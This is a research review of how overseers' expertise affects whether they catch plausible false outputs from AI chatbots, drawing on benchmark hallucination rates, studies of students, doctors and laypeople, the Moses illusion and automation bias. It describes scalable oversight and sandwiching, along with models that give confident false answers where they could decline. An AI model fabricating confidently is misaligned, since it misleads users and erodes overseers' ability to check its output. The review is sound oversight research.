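# How Overseer Expertise Affects Whether Plausible AI Fabrications Are Caught

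## What does it take to catch a plausible fabrication?

Some of what large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write is false but reads as fluently as the rest. The person who decides whether to accept a model's output is its overseer (in some experiments a weaker AI model takes that role). An overseer may know the subject well, slightly or not at all. Researchers have tried to measure how much this matters, and whether a search engine or a second AI system can make up for knowledge the overseer lacks. The findings matter to anyone who relies on a chatbot, and also for how companies build AI systems, since they train them partly by rewarding outputs that people approve of.

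*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual knowledge for AI models, includes a question about coke, the carbon-rich solid that ironmakers produce by baking coal. The question asks for coke's higher heating value, which is the heat it gives off when it burns completely, in million Btu per short ton. The correct answer is 24.8, and the paper's example of a wrong answer is "28.0 million Btu per short ton". A newcomer sees a figure with one decimal place, in the requested unit, and has no reason to prefer 24 to 28 or 35. A fuel engineer can tell that 28.0 must be too high without remembering the right figure, because pure carbon gives off about 28 million Btu per short ton and roughly a tenth of coke is ash that does not burn.

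### What counts as a fabrication

A fabrication is something an AI system presents as fact, working code or a real source, although it is false or does not exist. Most researchers call this "hallucination", but they often use the word more broadly. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) apply it to any output that is incorrect, or inconsistent with the conversation or the user's request. They labelled 800 chatbot answers from real conversations in 2023 and found 251 hallucinations, but 85 of those conflicted with the request rather than with the facts. For instance, when one user asked how to make amphetamine, the model explained what amphetamine is, which could be entirely true but does not answer the question.

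Subtle fabrications are harder to catch than blatant ones. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date, to write a true answer, a subtly false one and a blatantly false one to each of 54 questions. For a question about the colour of the sun seen from space, the true answer was white. The subtle fabrication was pale violet, supposedly because there is no atmosphere, and the blatant one was neon green, supposedly a closely guarded secret of space agencies. The study had 419 untrained adults rate such answers for accuracy from 1 to 5. Without any warning, they gave the true answers 3.98 on average, the subtle fabrications 3.29 and the blatant ones 2.56. The subtle fabrications still scored above the midpoint, so people leaned towards believing them. The neon-green sun is closer to an obvious slip, such as a misspelt name or a battle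 dated to the year 2206, which almost any reader can catch.

Unlike a lie, a fabrication doesn't require an intention to deceive. Nahar and colleagues make the same distinction between misinformation, which people can spread unwittingly, and disinformation, which people make or spread to do harm. The overseer's job is the same in both cases, but intent matters when interpreting experiments. Nahar's team got their false answers by asking the model to play a game, and Ren and colleagues argue that falsehoods produced on request differ from those that occur in ordinary use. Results about planted fabrications may therefore not apply to natural ones.

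An overseer who rejects a model's opinion, such as its view on whether steelmakers should give up coke, has not caught a fabrication. Two engineers can disagree about that even if they agree on every heating value.

Catching a fabrication is also a different task from telling whether a machine wrote the text. Many studies have tested whether people can distinguish machine-written prose from human prose, and Nahar and colleagues note in their review that people often do no better than chance. But the same model could write either 24.8 or 28.0 in the same sentence, so an overseer who correctly identifies the author as a machine is no closer to knowing which number is right.

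### Kinds of expertise and kinds of check

People use "expert" for at least three kinds of overseer. The fuel engineer has domain expertise, meaning knowledge of the output's subject. A reference librarian may know nothing about coke but have verification skill, which is knowing how to check a claim or source on any subject. The librarian knows where to find official energy tables and how to check whether a table covers coke or coal. Someone who uses chatbots all day has experience with AI tools. This person knows that models often give an exact figure where a careful human would hesitate, but has no view on whether this particular figure is right.

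The three do not always occur together in practice. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) had working scientists and a model developer assess the same AI answers about scientific papers. One question concerned how engineers tested an array of microphones before putting it into regular use. The model's answer was detailed, including that 8 of the 185 microphones needed replacing. The developer noted that crucial information was missing, but only the scientist identified it as the main early test, the source of most of the lessons about improving the array. The scientist also recorded an error about the order of events that the developer had missed. This is a single example, and it is not a clean case of fabrication because the scientist called the answer accurate but incomplete.

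Domain expertise does not guarantee skill at verification. In a second phase, ten more scientists assessed answers about papers they had written, so they had about as much domain expertise as anyone can have. They readily found errors of correctness and completeness, but a structured list of error types still appeared to help them see problems they had overlooked, particularly subtle hallucinations and bad citations. The sample is too small to measure the effect, but it suggests that a checklist can help reviewers catch errors that they may miss when relying on experience in the field alone.

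The kind of expertise an overseer needs depends on how a claim has to be checked. Some fabrications can be caught by looking something up. For references, an existence check finds out whether a cited work, software package or court case is real, and it needs little more than a good index. In 2023, a lawyer used ChatGPT to draft a court document that contained an invented precedent, which a search of a case database would have exposed. A support check finds out whether a real source says what the model cites it for, which requires reading and understanding the source. Even a plain figure can mislead a careless checker. The correct value for coke is about 27.3 when converted to metric tonnes, close enough to a claimed 28.0 to reassure someone who hasn't noticed the unit.

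An overseer can catch other fabrications by running a test. One conversation that Ren and colleagues labelled involves a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.20 together and the ball costs $0.20 more than the bat. The model set up the right equation but made a mistake in the algebra. An overseer can test any answer without algebra by checking the sum and difference of the two prices ($0.50 for the bat and $0.70 for the ball work). An overseer can also test code by running it on inputs with known results, although passing shows only that the code works on those inputs.

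An overseer must know the subject to notice the remaining fabrications. Ren's team give another example, in which a user asked whether an object falling from 100 metres hits the ground with the same energy it gains when lifted to that height. The model said no, but then gave the same formula for both energies, so an attentive reader could catch the contradiction without knowing any physics. The formula is also wrong, because it multiplies mass by gravitational *force* and height. The middle term should be gravitational acceleration, since the force already includes the mass. The explanation attached to the label mentions only the wrong conclusion. A newcomer could look up the formula in a minute, but would first need some reason to doubt it.

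Domain knowledge thus gives an overseer a reason to doubt a claim, as well as the correct answer. Some errors also can't be checked by looking up a single page. Martin-Boyle and colleagues list a few that experts can recognise: a technical history told in the wrong order, a misdescribed causal relationship in an experiment, and two theories conflated because they look alike on the surface.

### Measuring how well an overseer does

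Suppose an overseer reads a batch of claims and flags the ones that seem false. The hit rate is the share of fabrications the overseer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound claims the overseer flags. A hit rate alone is very weak evidence that the overseer can tell fabrications from sound claims, because anyone can reach 100% by flagging everything.

Psychologists combine the two rates into one measure of sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), which expresses how well someone tells fabricated from sound output apart from any general readiness to flag:

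d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion to a number of standard deviations from the middle of a normal distribution, marking the point with that proportion of the area under the bell curve to its left. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. In the model behind the formula, every claim strikes the overseer as more or less suspicious. Sound claims scatter around one average level of suspicion and fabrications around a higher one, with the same spread, and the overseer flags any claim above a personal threshold. The measure d′ is the distance between the two averages, and it is 0 for an overseer who flags at random.

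Suppose an expert flags 80% of fabrications and 10% of sound claims, which gives a d′ of 0.84 − (−1.28), or about 2.1. A novice flags 40% of fabrications and 20% of sound claims, which gives a d′ of −0.25 − (−0.84), or about 0.6. Telling the novice to be more suspicious lowers the threshold and raises the hit rate, but if d′ stays at 0.6, the novice reaches the expert's 80% only by also flagging 60% of the sound claims.

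We should therefore ask of every experiment on oversight whether an aid makes people more discerning or just more suspicious. In the study by Nahar and colleagues, half the participants saw a warning that answers might contain inaccurate information. With the warning, the average rating fell from 3.29 to 3.13 for subtle fabrications and from 2.56 to 2.30 for blatant ones, while ratings for true answers barely changed (3.98 and 4.00). These are ratings rather than flags, so they do not give a d′. The improvement was small, but the pattern is what better discernment would produce.

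The two rates also don't show how much work the flags create, which depends on how common fabrications are. The table applies the invented rates to 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false in the first case and 5 in the second.

| Overseer | False claims in 1,000 | Caught | Missed | Sound claims wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 50 | 40 | 10 | 95 | 30% |
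| Novice | 50 | 20 | 30 | 190 | 10% |
| Expert | 5 | 4 | 1 | about 100 | 4% |
| Novice | 5 | 2 | 3 | 199 | 1% |

With 50 false claims, fabrications make up 5% of what the overseers receive, 1.2% of what the expert lets through and 3.8% of what the novice lets through. The novice has therefore raised 210 flags for a rather small reduction. With 5 false claims, both overseers are as sensitive as before, but even the expert finds only one fabrication in every 26 flags. A person in that position may well start to flag less, which can lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking.

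All these measures depend on knowing which claims are false, but even trained annotators can disagree about that. Three of them independently labelled the first 200 conversations for Ren and colleagues, and their agreement on whether an answer contained a hallucination was 0.591 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, a score usually described as "moderate". Some of an overseer's apparent misses and false alarms will therefore be errors in the labels.

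### How often current models answer wrongly

The best recent figures on how often models produce false facts come from Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing firm that employs the team behind the AA-Omniscience test. Jackson and colleagues give the model no search engine or other tool and instruct it to answer only if it is confident. The questions have short, exact answers that only an expert in the field would know. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the current version, which has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and engineering.

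Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a model's "hallucination rate" as its wrong answers divided by all its responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals to answer. The name is easy to misread, because the rate measures how often a model answers wrongly when it does not have the right answer. A model that gets 60 questions out of 100 right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20 has a hallucination rate of 50%, although only 20 of its 80 answers are false.

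By that measure, the leading models of autumn 2026 differ widely. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

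The share of *all* questions that a model answers wrongly is lower, and is the figure to compare with the worked example. Carbon gets 58% right and its 11% rate applies to the other 42%, so it gives about 5 wrong answers per 100 questions. This happens to match the 50 false claims in 1,000 above. For Opus 5.5, the firm's net score (correct answers minus wrong ones) is 48, which together with a 50% rate implies about 17 wrong answers per 100. Neither figure describes everyday use, where questions are easier and models can often search.

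Knowing more does not make a model guess less. Carbon's accuracy is ten percentage points higher than Argon's, but its hallucination rate is nearly three times as high. GPT-6.2 Astra has the second-best factual knowledge of any model on the test, yet when it doesn't know an answer, it gives a false one more than half the time. An overseer who gets used to Astra being right will see its errors stated as confidently as its correct answers, on questions that few people could answer themselves.

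### When no expert is available

Expert checking is slow and expensive, and on some tasks an AI system's answers may draw on more knowledge than any checker has. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems on tasks the overseer could not judge unaided. The aid might be a search engine, a second model that points out possible faults, or a debate between two models that the overseer judges.

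Researchers test such methods with an experiment called sandwiching, in which the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts oversee the model with some aid but no help from the experts, who score the result afterwards. In the case of coke, people who had never heard of it would use a search engine to decide whether to accept a model's answers about fuels, and a fuel engineer would then mark their decisions. If their decisions came close to the engineer's own, the search engine would have made up for most of the missing knowledge. The engineer can't help until the end because the experiment simulates a future in which there is no engineer to ask. Researchers can therefore try sandwiching only on questions that some human can still mark, so the experiment can't show whether a method that works there would keep working on questions that no human can mark.

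## How much better are knowledgeable people than novices at catching false claims?

In one recent study, people learning statistics from a chatbot reported about 15% of its errors. In another, engineering students rejected about 92% of a model's wrong solutions to problems from courses they had taken or were taking. The studies differ in too many ways besides participants' knowledge for the gap between these figures to show how much knowing the subject helps. Researchers who compare more and less knowledgeable people on the same answers mostly find smaller gaps.

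### Why novices rarely doubt a wrong answer

For *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), Li, Song and colleagues built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics and programmed it to make factual errors about the subject. The 177 participants, a mix of college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems on a site resembling an online course. They could consult the chatbot, an online textbook and a search engine. A button under every chatbot answer let them report a problem, and the team offered a small bonus for reports. Learners still had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), an account in Stevens News, from Li's university.

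Scores on the practice problems suggest that most learners did not notice the errors, though some may have noticed one without reporting it. Participants who encountered errors got 25 to 30% of those problems right, compared with 60 to 66% in a group whose chatbot made none.

Part of the explanation is that some participants saw no need to check an answer unless it conflicted with what they already knew. In an invented example, a chatbot defines the median of a set of numbers as the point halfway between the smallest and the largest. The median is actually the middle value once the numbers are in order, so for 1, 2, 3, 4 and 90 it is 3, not 45.5. A learner who has never met the median knows nothing that conflicts with the claim, and one who vaguely remembers that the median is "the middle" finds that the claim fits. Only someone who already knows the right definition would notice a conflict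 and see a reason to check.

The rule fails because "I know this is right" and "I know nothing against this" both feel like an absence of conflict. Wrong beliefs make it worse, because a learner who thinks the median is the halfway point will see a conflict when the chatbot gives the correct definition. For a novice, the rule flags few false claims and perhaps just as many true ones, which means a sensitivity near zero. This lack of conflict also explains why the textbook and the search engine helped so little, since people who feel no doubt have no reason to open them.

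Other participants assumed that the chatbot knew better than they did. Participants who trusted it less correctly reported its errors more often. Errors also hurt performance on the practice problems more among participants with less prior knowledge of statistics. This suggests that knowledge protects learners, but it doesn't show whether more knowledgeable participants caught more errors.

### Students who could often solve the problem themselves

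In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) surveyed 38 engineering students who had taken or were taking mechanics, electricity and magnetism, or both. The students read four multiple-choice problems, each with a solution in which OpenAI's GPT-5.1 picked an option and briefly justified it. They then said whether each solution was correct.

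Of the 38 students, 36 rejected one of the two wrong solutions and 34 rejected the other. Four students rejected one of the two correct solutions, and 12 rejected the other. The hit rate was therefore 92% and the false-alarm rate 21%, which gives a d′ of about 2.2, compared with 2.1 for the invented expert in the earlier worked example. According to one sentence in the paper's results, students did worse on the wrong solutions than on the correct ones, but the counts show the opposite.

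The students had already studied the material, which probably explains some of the contrast with Li's learners. Deutsch and Oca took their problems from standard tests of basic concepts, so many of the students could presumably work out the answer and see whether GPT-5.1 had picked the same option, without having to find the flaw in its explanation. But Deutsch and Oca did not test whether the students could solve the problems unaided, and they had no comparison group of people who had never taken the courses.

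The students also only had to judge, and half of what they judged was wrong. Li's learners were trying to get through a statistics lesson, and checking the chatbot took time away from it. We would expect the students to flag more, both correctly and mistakenly, and their false-alarm rate of 21% fits that.

The errors also differed. GPT-5.1 made its own errors by choosing the wrong option from a short list, whereas Li's team planted theirs in a chatbot's explanations, where a reader has no list of alternatives to compare and no hint about which sentence to doubt.

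Finally, the 92% hit rate comes from 76 judgments of only two wrong solutions. Rejection rates can vary widely between solutions, since three times as many students rejected one correct solution as rejected the other. A different pair of wrong solutions might have given a very different hit rate.

In an older study, *Unreflected Acceptance*, Krupp, Steinert and colleagues (2023) gave 27 students, mostly of physics and engineering, four problems adapted from the International Physics Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The students could use ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. The team chose problems that neither the students nor the chatbot could solve straight away. Physicists judged only about 22% of the chatbot's answers correct, but the students approved 57% of the wrong answers and 91% of the right ones. These percentages match the study's totals only if neutral ratings are excluded.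 With those excluded, the students rejected 43% of wrong answers (the hit rate) and 9% of right ones (the false-alarm rate), for a d′ of about 1.2.

Students with a solid background in physics did much better than chance on the Olympiad problems, but they still missed more than half of the errors. A current model would get many of these problems right, so its errors would tend to fall on harder problems, where students are even less able to work out the answer themselves.

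### A little more knowledge helps only up to a point

In *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?*, Dahlkemper, Lahme and Klein (2023) gave the same students questions of varying difficulty. They analysed ratings from 97 physics students, most of them in their first semester. Each of the three questions came with four answers, all labelled as ChatGPT's. The researchers wrote the one correct answer to each question, and ChatGPT wrote the other three, all of which were wrong, imprecise, incomplete or misleading. Before seeing the answers, students estimated how many points out of six they would have scored on the question in an exam.

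Most of the students had already seen the easiest question, about rolling motion, as an exercise. They rated the correct answer 4.0 out of 5 for scientific accuracy and ChatGPT's three answers about 2.1 on average. The gap was wider among students who expected a higher exam score, and expected score accounted for about 14% of the variation in the gap. For a harder question on waves, it accounted for 11%.

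The link disappeared on the hardest question, which asked why scraps of paper in a stirred glass of water end up in the middle of the bottom. (Friction slows the water near the bottom, which sets up a second, weaker flow that carries the scraps inwards along the bottom.) One of ChatGPT's answers wrongly credited a "buoyancy effect" and a "natural balancing of the currents". Students rated this answer's language about as highly as the correct answer's, and its accuracy only slightly lower. The difference in accuracy ratings was statistically significant, although the paper's abstract describes the two answers as equally well rated.

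Physics faculty had rated the same answers in a pilot, and they distinguished the correct answers from the faulty ones more clearly than the students did. However, only three to seven of them rated the full set for any question, and one called the correct explanation of the paper scraps unsuitable, then admitted in a comment to having rushed. Still, the pattern makes sense. Knowledge continued to matter on the hardest question, but hardly any students had enough of it, so knowing more than other students no longer helped.

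People's estimates of their own exam performance are a weak measure of knowledge, since people often overrate themselves. *When the Robotic Maths Tutor is Wrong*, by Helal, Holthaus and colleagues, measured knowledge directly by having 77 primary-school pupils answer maths questions. The pupils also judged the answers of a robot that ran on ChatGPT. Most could tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and those who answered the questions correctly themselves were better at identifying its mistakes. This is the most direct support for the idea that what counts is an overseer's ability to answer the question, although school arithmetic is very different from the AI claims that worry people.

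### Doctors with more and less experience

A few medical studies compare people who all have some training. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, collected 70 questions about drug treatment that hospital staff had sent to an advice centre in Hannover in 2023. Three doctors read two answers to each question, one from the centre's physicians and one from GPT-3.5, and noted whether they detected any factual error.

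| Doctor's experience | ChatGPT's answers flagged (of 70) | Physicians' answers flagged (of 70) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 32 | 4 |
| 4 years | 23 | 5 |
| 23 years, specialist in clinical pharmacology | 39 | 12 |

Krichevsky and colleagues conclude that detection rates reflected expertise, because the specialist flagged the most answers. But the doctor with four years' experience flagged fewer of ChatGPT's answers than the doctor with one year. The study had only one doctor at each level, so the differences could easily be due to the individual doctors rather than their expertise.

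The study also had no answer key, so nobody knows which flags were right. The specialist flagged about a fifth more of ChatGPT's answers than the least experienced doctor did, but three times as many of the physicians' answers. The specialist may have been better at spotting real errors or may have applied a stricter standard (the doctors' comments show that they sometimes counted omissions as errors). If all of ChatGPT's answers were wrong and all of the physicians' were right, d′ would be about 1.5 for the least experienced doctor and about 1.1 for the specialist. That assumption is certainly false, but the calculation shows that the specialist was not necessarily better at telling wrong answers from right ones.

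Some of ChatGPT's errors were also crude by a doctor's standards. It described Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller, and tazobactam, which doctors give alongside an antibiotic, as a sedative. A first-year doctor should recognise both mistakes, though most patients would not. The comparison may therefore understate how much a specialist helps in catching subtler errors.

*Feasibility of a Specialized Large Language Model for Postgraduate Medical Examination Preparation* (Leong, Nambiar and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence comparing examiners with exam candidates. The researchers adapted GPT-4 to give feedback on practice exam answers in anaesthesiology, and both groups labelled problems in the feedback. The researchers used "hallucination" only for incorrect information that could cause moderate to major harm to a patient, and "deviation" for departures from usual practice that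 were unlikely to harm anyone. Examiners labelled hallucinations in 57 of the 249 responses they reviewed (23%), and candidates did so in 10 of 67 (15%). Examiners labelled deviations in 67% of responses and candidates in 31%.

Leong and colleagues call the two groups' rates of hallucination labelling comparable because the difference was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence of equality, since the candidates reviewed only 67 responses. The figures are compatible with anything from a slight advantage for the candidates to an advantage of about 18 percentage points for the examiners. The larger gap on deviations fits the idea that expertise matters most for subtle problems, but some of it may reflect differing opinions about usual practice. The two groups also reviewed different numbers of responses, again without an answer key. The candidates were hardly novices, as each had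 at least 32 months of experience in anaesthesia.

People with more expertise sometimes object less. In *When AI speaks like a specialist*, a study of answers about inflammatory bowel disease written by humans and by ChatGPT, specialists in the disease rated the answers 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy, while other clinicians rated them 3.96. If the answers were mostly sound, the specialists' knowledge would have led them to raise fewer false alarms.

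### Laypeople judging medical advice

People without medical training reject some medical claims, but how well they judge them varies enormously between studies. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 96 members of the public judged whether answers to medical questions were valid. Some answers came from GPT-3, which is now very old, and others from doctors. Participants accepted 95% of GPT-3's high-accuracy answers, 87% of its low-accuracy ones and only 81% of the doctors' answers. If rejecting an answer counts as flagging it, their hit rate on GPT-3's answers was 13%, their false-alarm rate was 5% and their d′ was about 0.5.

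The accuracy labels may be too harsh, though. Four physicians assigned them, and an answer counted as low-accuracy when most of their verdicts on it were "maybe" or worse. The physicians knew that a machine had written the answers, and in a follow-up, Shekar and colleagues found that physicians rated such answers higher when they did not know the source. Some of the "low-accuracy" answers may therefore have been acceptable, and the public may be less gullible than the figures suggest.

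A similar problem affects *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* (Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues, 2024), in which 64 patients and 15 specialists rated GPT-4's answers to 100 questions from a patient forum. The specialists marked 16 answers as potentially harmful. They rated those answers 3.84 out of 5 for correctness, against 4.62 for the rest, and also found them less useful. Patients found them just as useful as the others. In some cases a patient would have needed to know quite specialised facts to object, such as that gallstones larger than 3 cm carry a higher risk of cancer.

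The gap between specialists and patients looks like a clear difference in knowledge, but it is partly circular, because the specialists who marked an answer as harmful were also the ones rating it. The specialists also disagreed with each other. Three of them read every answer, and for 15 of the 16 answers marked as harmful, only one of the three objected. The researchers also asked patients a different question, whether the answer would have helped them rather than whether it was correct.

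Laypeople did considerably better in *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), a survey in which 115 adults read 15 short chatbot conversations about five common complaints. One reply for each complaint was inaccurate. Participants disagreed that the advice was accurate 58% of the time for inaccurate replies and 14% of the time for accurate ones, so their d′ was about 1.3. They rejected bad advice most often on heartburn (77%) and least often on chest pain and on headache with disturbed vision (42% each). Denecke and Gabarron decided themselves which replies were inaccurate, without a clinician.

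The public's d′ of 1.3 is slightly higher than that of the physics students in Krupp's study, but this doesn't mean the public is better at medicine than the students are at physics. Everyday health advice is easier to judge than Olympiad problems, and the choice of items can affect d′ more than differences in expertise between studies do.

### Asking people about their expertise

Several researchers asked participants how much they knew instead of testing them. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, collected 2,318 judgments of news items from 1,054 people and reported that "domain expertise" predicted accuracy. They measured expertise as self-reported familiarity with fake news, which is closer to verification skill than to knowledge of any subject. It had a correlation of 0.35 with accuracy in judging whether a human or a machine wrote the item, and 0.29 with accuracy in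 judging whether the news was real or fake. The second correlation corresponds to about 8% of the variation in accuracy.

The evidence on whether experience with AI tools helps is mixed. In Deutsch and Oca's survey, students who used AI more often judged the solutions less accurately (a correlation of −0.36). Students who were more confident of spotting errors also tended to do worse, though that could be chance. In Li's study, by contrast, learners with less chatbot experience were less likely to report errors. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people using a chatbot to look up information, may help explain the difference. When the chatbot was wrong, people who trusted it more were right less often, while people with more "chatbot literacy" were right more often. Frequent chatbot use can accompany either greater trust or greater literacy. All of these findings are correlations,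 and Deutsch and Oca's are based on only 38 students who made four judgments each.

### How large is the advantage?

To estimate the gap between novices and specialists well, researchers would need to test people's knowledge, give both groups the same answers, and determine in advance which answers were false. No comparison so far has done all three.

| Study | Who was compared | Evidence of knowledge | Same answers for both groups | Who decided what was wrong |
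|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dahlkemper and colleagues | Physics students and faculty | Students' own estimates; faculty's jobs | Yes | The researchers |
| Krichevsky and colleagues | Three doctors | Years of experience | Yes | The same three doctors |
| Leong and colleagues | Examiners and candidates | Professional role | No | The examiners and candidates |
| Armbruster and colleagues | Specialists and patients | Profession | Yes | The same specialists |

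Helal and colleagues tested knowledge, but only among children. Krupp's team gave their students a physics test beforehand and found that higher scorers solved more of the Olympiad problems with ChatGPT's help, but this doesn't show that they caught more of its errors.

Among professionally trained people, the more expert flag between 1.2 and 2.2 times as many problems as the less expert. The lower figure comes from comparing the most and least experienced doctors in Hannover, and the higher one from the examiners' labelling of minor deviations. For errors that could seriously harm a patient, the examiners' ratio was about 1.5, which could be due to chance. Nobody has shown that the additional flags were correct, so the gain in sensitivity could be smaller or larger than these ratios suggest.

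The advantage is probably much bigger when people who could answer the question unaided are compared with true novices. Li's 15% and Deutsch and Oca's 92% are consistent with this, but the 77-point gap also reflects the effects of being told to judge, easier errors and chance in the choice of two problems. The safest conclusion is that the advantage is large when the overseer could have produced the right answer, and shrinks quickly when the question goes beyond what the overseer knows, even if the overseer has studied the subject for years.

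## Why do experts still miss fabrications?

Someone who knows enough to catch a fabrication can still let it through. The overseer has to read the false claim, suspect it, recall the relevant knowledge, check the claim if memory isn't enough, and then reject or correct it. The fuel engineer from the coke example could skim past the figure of 28.0, or read it without thinking of the ash. The engineer could also doubt the figure but not look it up, or look it up and leave it in the report because it is only 13% too high.

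An expert who rarely fails at any one step can still fail often overall. If an expert gets each of the five steps right 90% of the time, provided the earlier ones went right, they catch about 59% of fabrications (0.9⁵). Real checking is less orderly, since readers often become suspicious because they remember a fact. But separating the steps helps explain why more knowledge sometimes makes little difference. Knowledge improves recall, but it doesn't help an expert who skims or doesn't look things up.

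### Errors that people could have spotted

Since 1981, psychologists have studied how people fail to suspect an error or recall what they know by asking questions such as "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ..." Many people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. In early experiments, people who knew the right name missed such substitutions about half the time. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion, and they call the wider failure to use what one knows "knowledge neglect".

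*The Moses illusion* describes the best-supported explanation, which is that people detect errors in two passes. Readers first compare a question loosely with memory, and inspect it closely only if something seems wrong. In a question about the ark, Moses gets through the first pass because he resembles Noah, another Old Testament figure to whom God gave commands involving water. If the question names Nixon instead, the illusion disappears. Nahar's participants likewise found a pale violet sun easier to believe than a neon green one. Language models produce words that suit the context, so many of their fabrications are probably close enough to the truth to get through the first pass.

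Expertise reduces the Moses illusion but doesn't eliminate it. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, gave biology and history graduate students questions from both fields, so each student was an expert in only one. One question asked in which US state the forty-niners were searching for oil. (They were searching for gold, in California.) The students were told to watch for errors, and they fell for fewer in their own field. But they still missed some there, even when the errors were bold and underlined.

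The false word was in bold, so the students probably read it. They had been told to look for errors and shown where to look, but they still seem not to have compared the word with what they knew. Cantor and Marsh suggest that people often judge truth by a shortcut, such as whether a statement seems roughly right, because it usually works and is faster than searching memory, and experts evidently do the same.

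Repetition also makes false statements more believable. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) reviewed 182 studies of this effect, with 31,184 participants, in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (2015), Fazio and colleagues found that repetition made falsehoods more believable even to people who knew better, contrary to psychologists' long-held assumption that it affected only people who did not know the answer. For example, someone who knows that the skirt Scots wear is called a kilt becomes slightly more inclined to believe it is called a sari after reading that claim once. An overseer may see the same false figure in a chatbot's answer, in its summary and again in a follow-up, and this repetition could make the figure more believable.

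Fazio's team concluded that a feeling of familiarity can keep people from checking a statement against what they know. Later experiments cast doubt on this. Repetition had a smaller effect on belief in obviously implausible falsehoods, and the results fitted better with a model in which people consult their knowledge first and rely on familiarity only when that fails. If that model is right, repetition should increase belief in a false statement more when the statement is close to the truth, because memory is then less likely to contradict it.

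A missed error can also damage the knowledge the overseer will need next time. In *Memory and the Moses illusion*, Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010) found that people who overlooked a false detail were more likely to give it later as the answer to a general-knowledge question, even if they had known the correct answer beforehand. But the graduate students Cantor and Marsh studied repeated fewer errors from their own field, so deep expertise may offer some protection that general knowledge does not.

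### Deferring to a machine that is usually right

Experts have a further reason not to doubt a claim when it comes from a system with a good record. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of how AI is changing doctors' reasoning, reports that researchers first described automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated systems, in aviation and later among doctors who used decision-support software.

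*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the clearest test with a chatbot, a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT (running on GPT-4o, now an old model) as well as ordinary medical references. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases. Three doctors then scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing who was in which group.

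Physicians given error-free suggestions averaged 84.9% on reasoning, and those given planted errors averaged 73.3%. The difference after adjustment was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). On the most likely diagnosis, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. These averages include three cases in which both groups received sound suggestions. If the planted errors did not lower scores on those cases, the adjusted loss on the other three was about 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the most likely diagnosis.

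Participants could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's suggestions, and about 70% in each group did, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician. The rest presumably did not see the errors, so the effect on those who did was probably larger than the average effect across all participants.

Automation bias may not explain all of this loss, although the researchers attributed the loss to it in their conclusion. The comparison group received good suggestions on all six cases, so a physician who caught every planted error would still have lacked the help that group got on the three cases with errors. The researchers would have needed a third group that worked without ChatGPT to separate the effect of misplaced trust from that of missing help.

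Studies of radiologists show how reliance on AI varies with experience. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists used the standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. In a 2025 study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), once with AI annotations and once without. Some annotations marked harmless features, such as a funnel-shaped widening where an artery branches off.

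| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Scans called unremarkable, no AI | Same scans called unremarkable, false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

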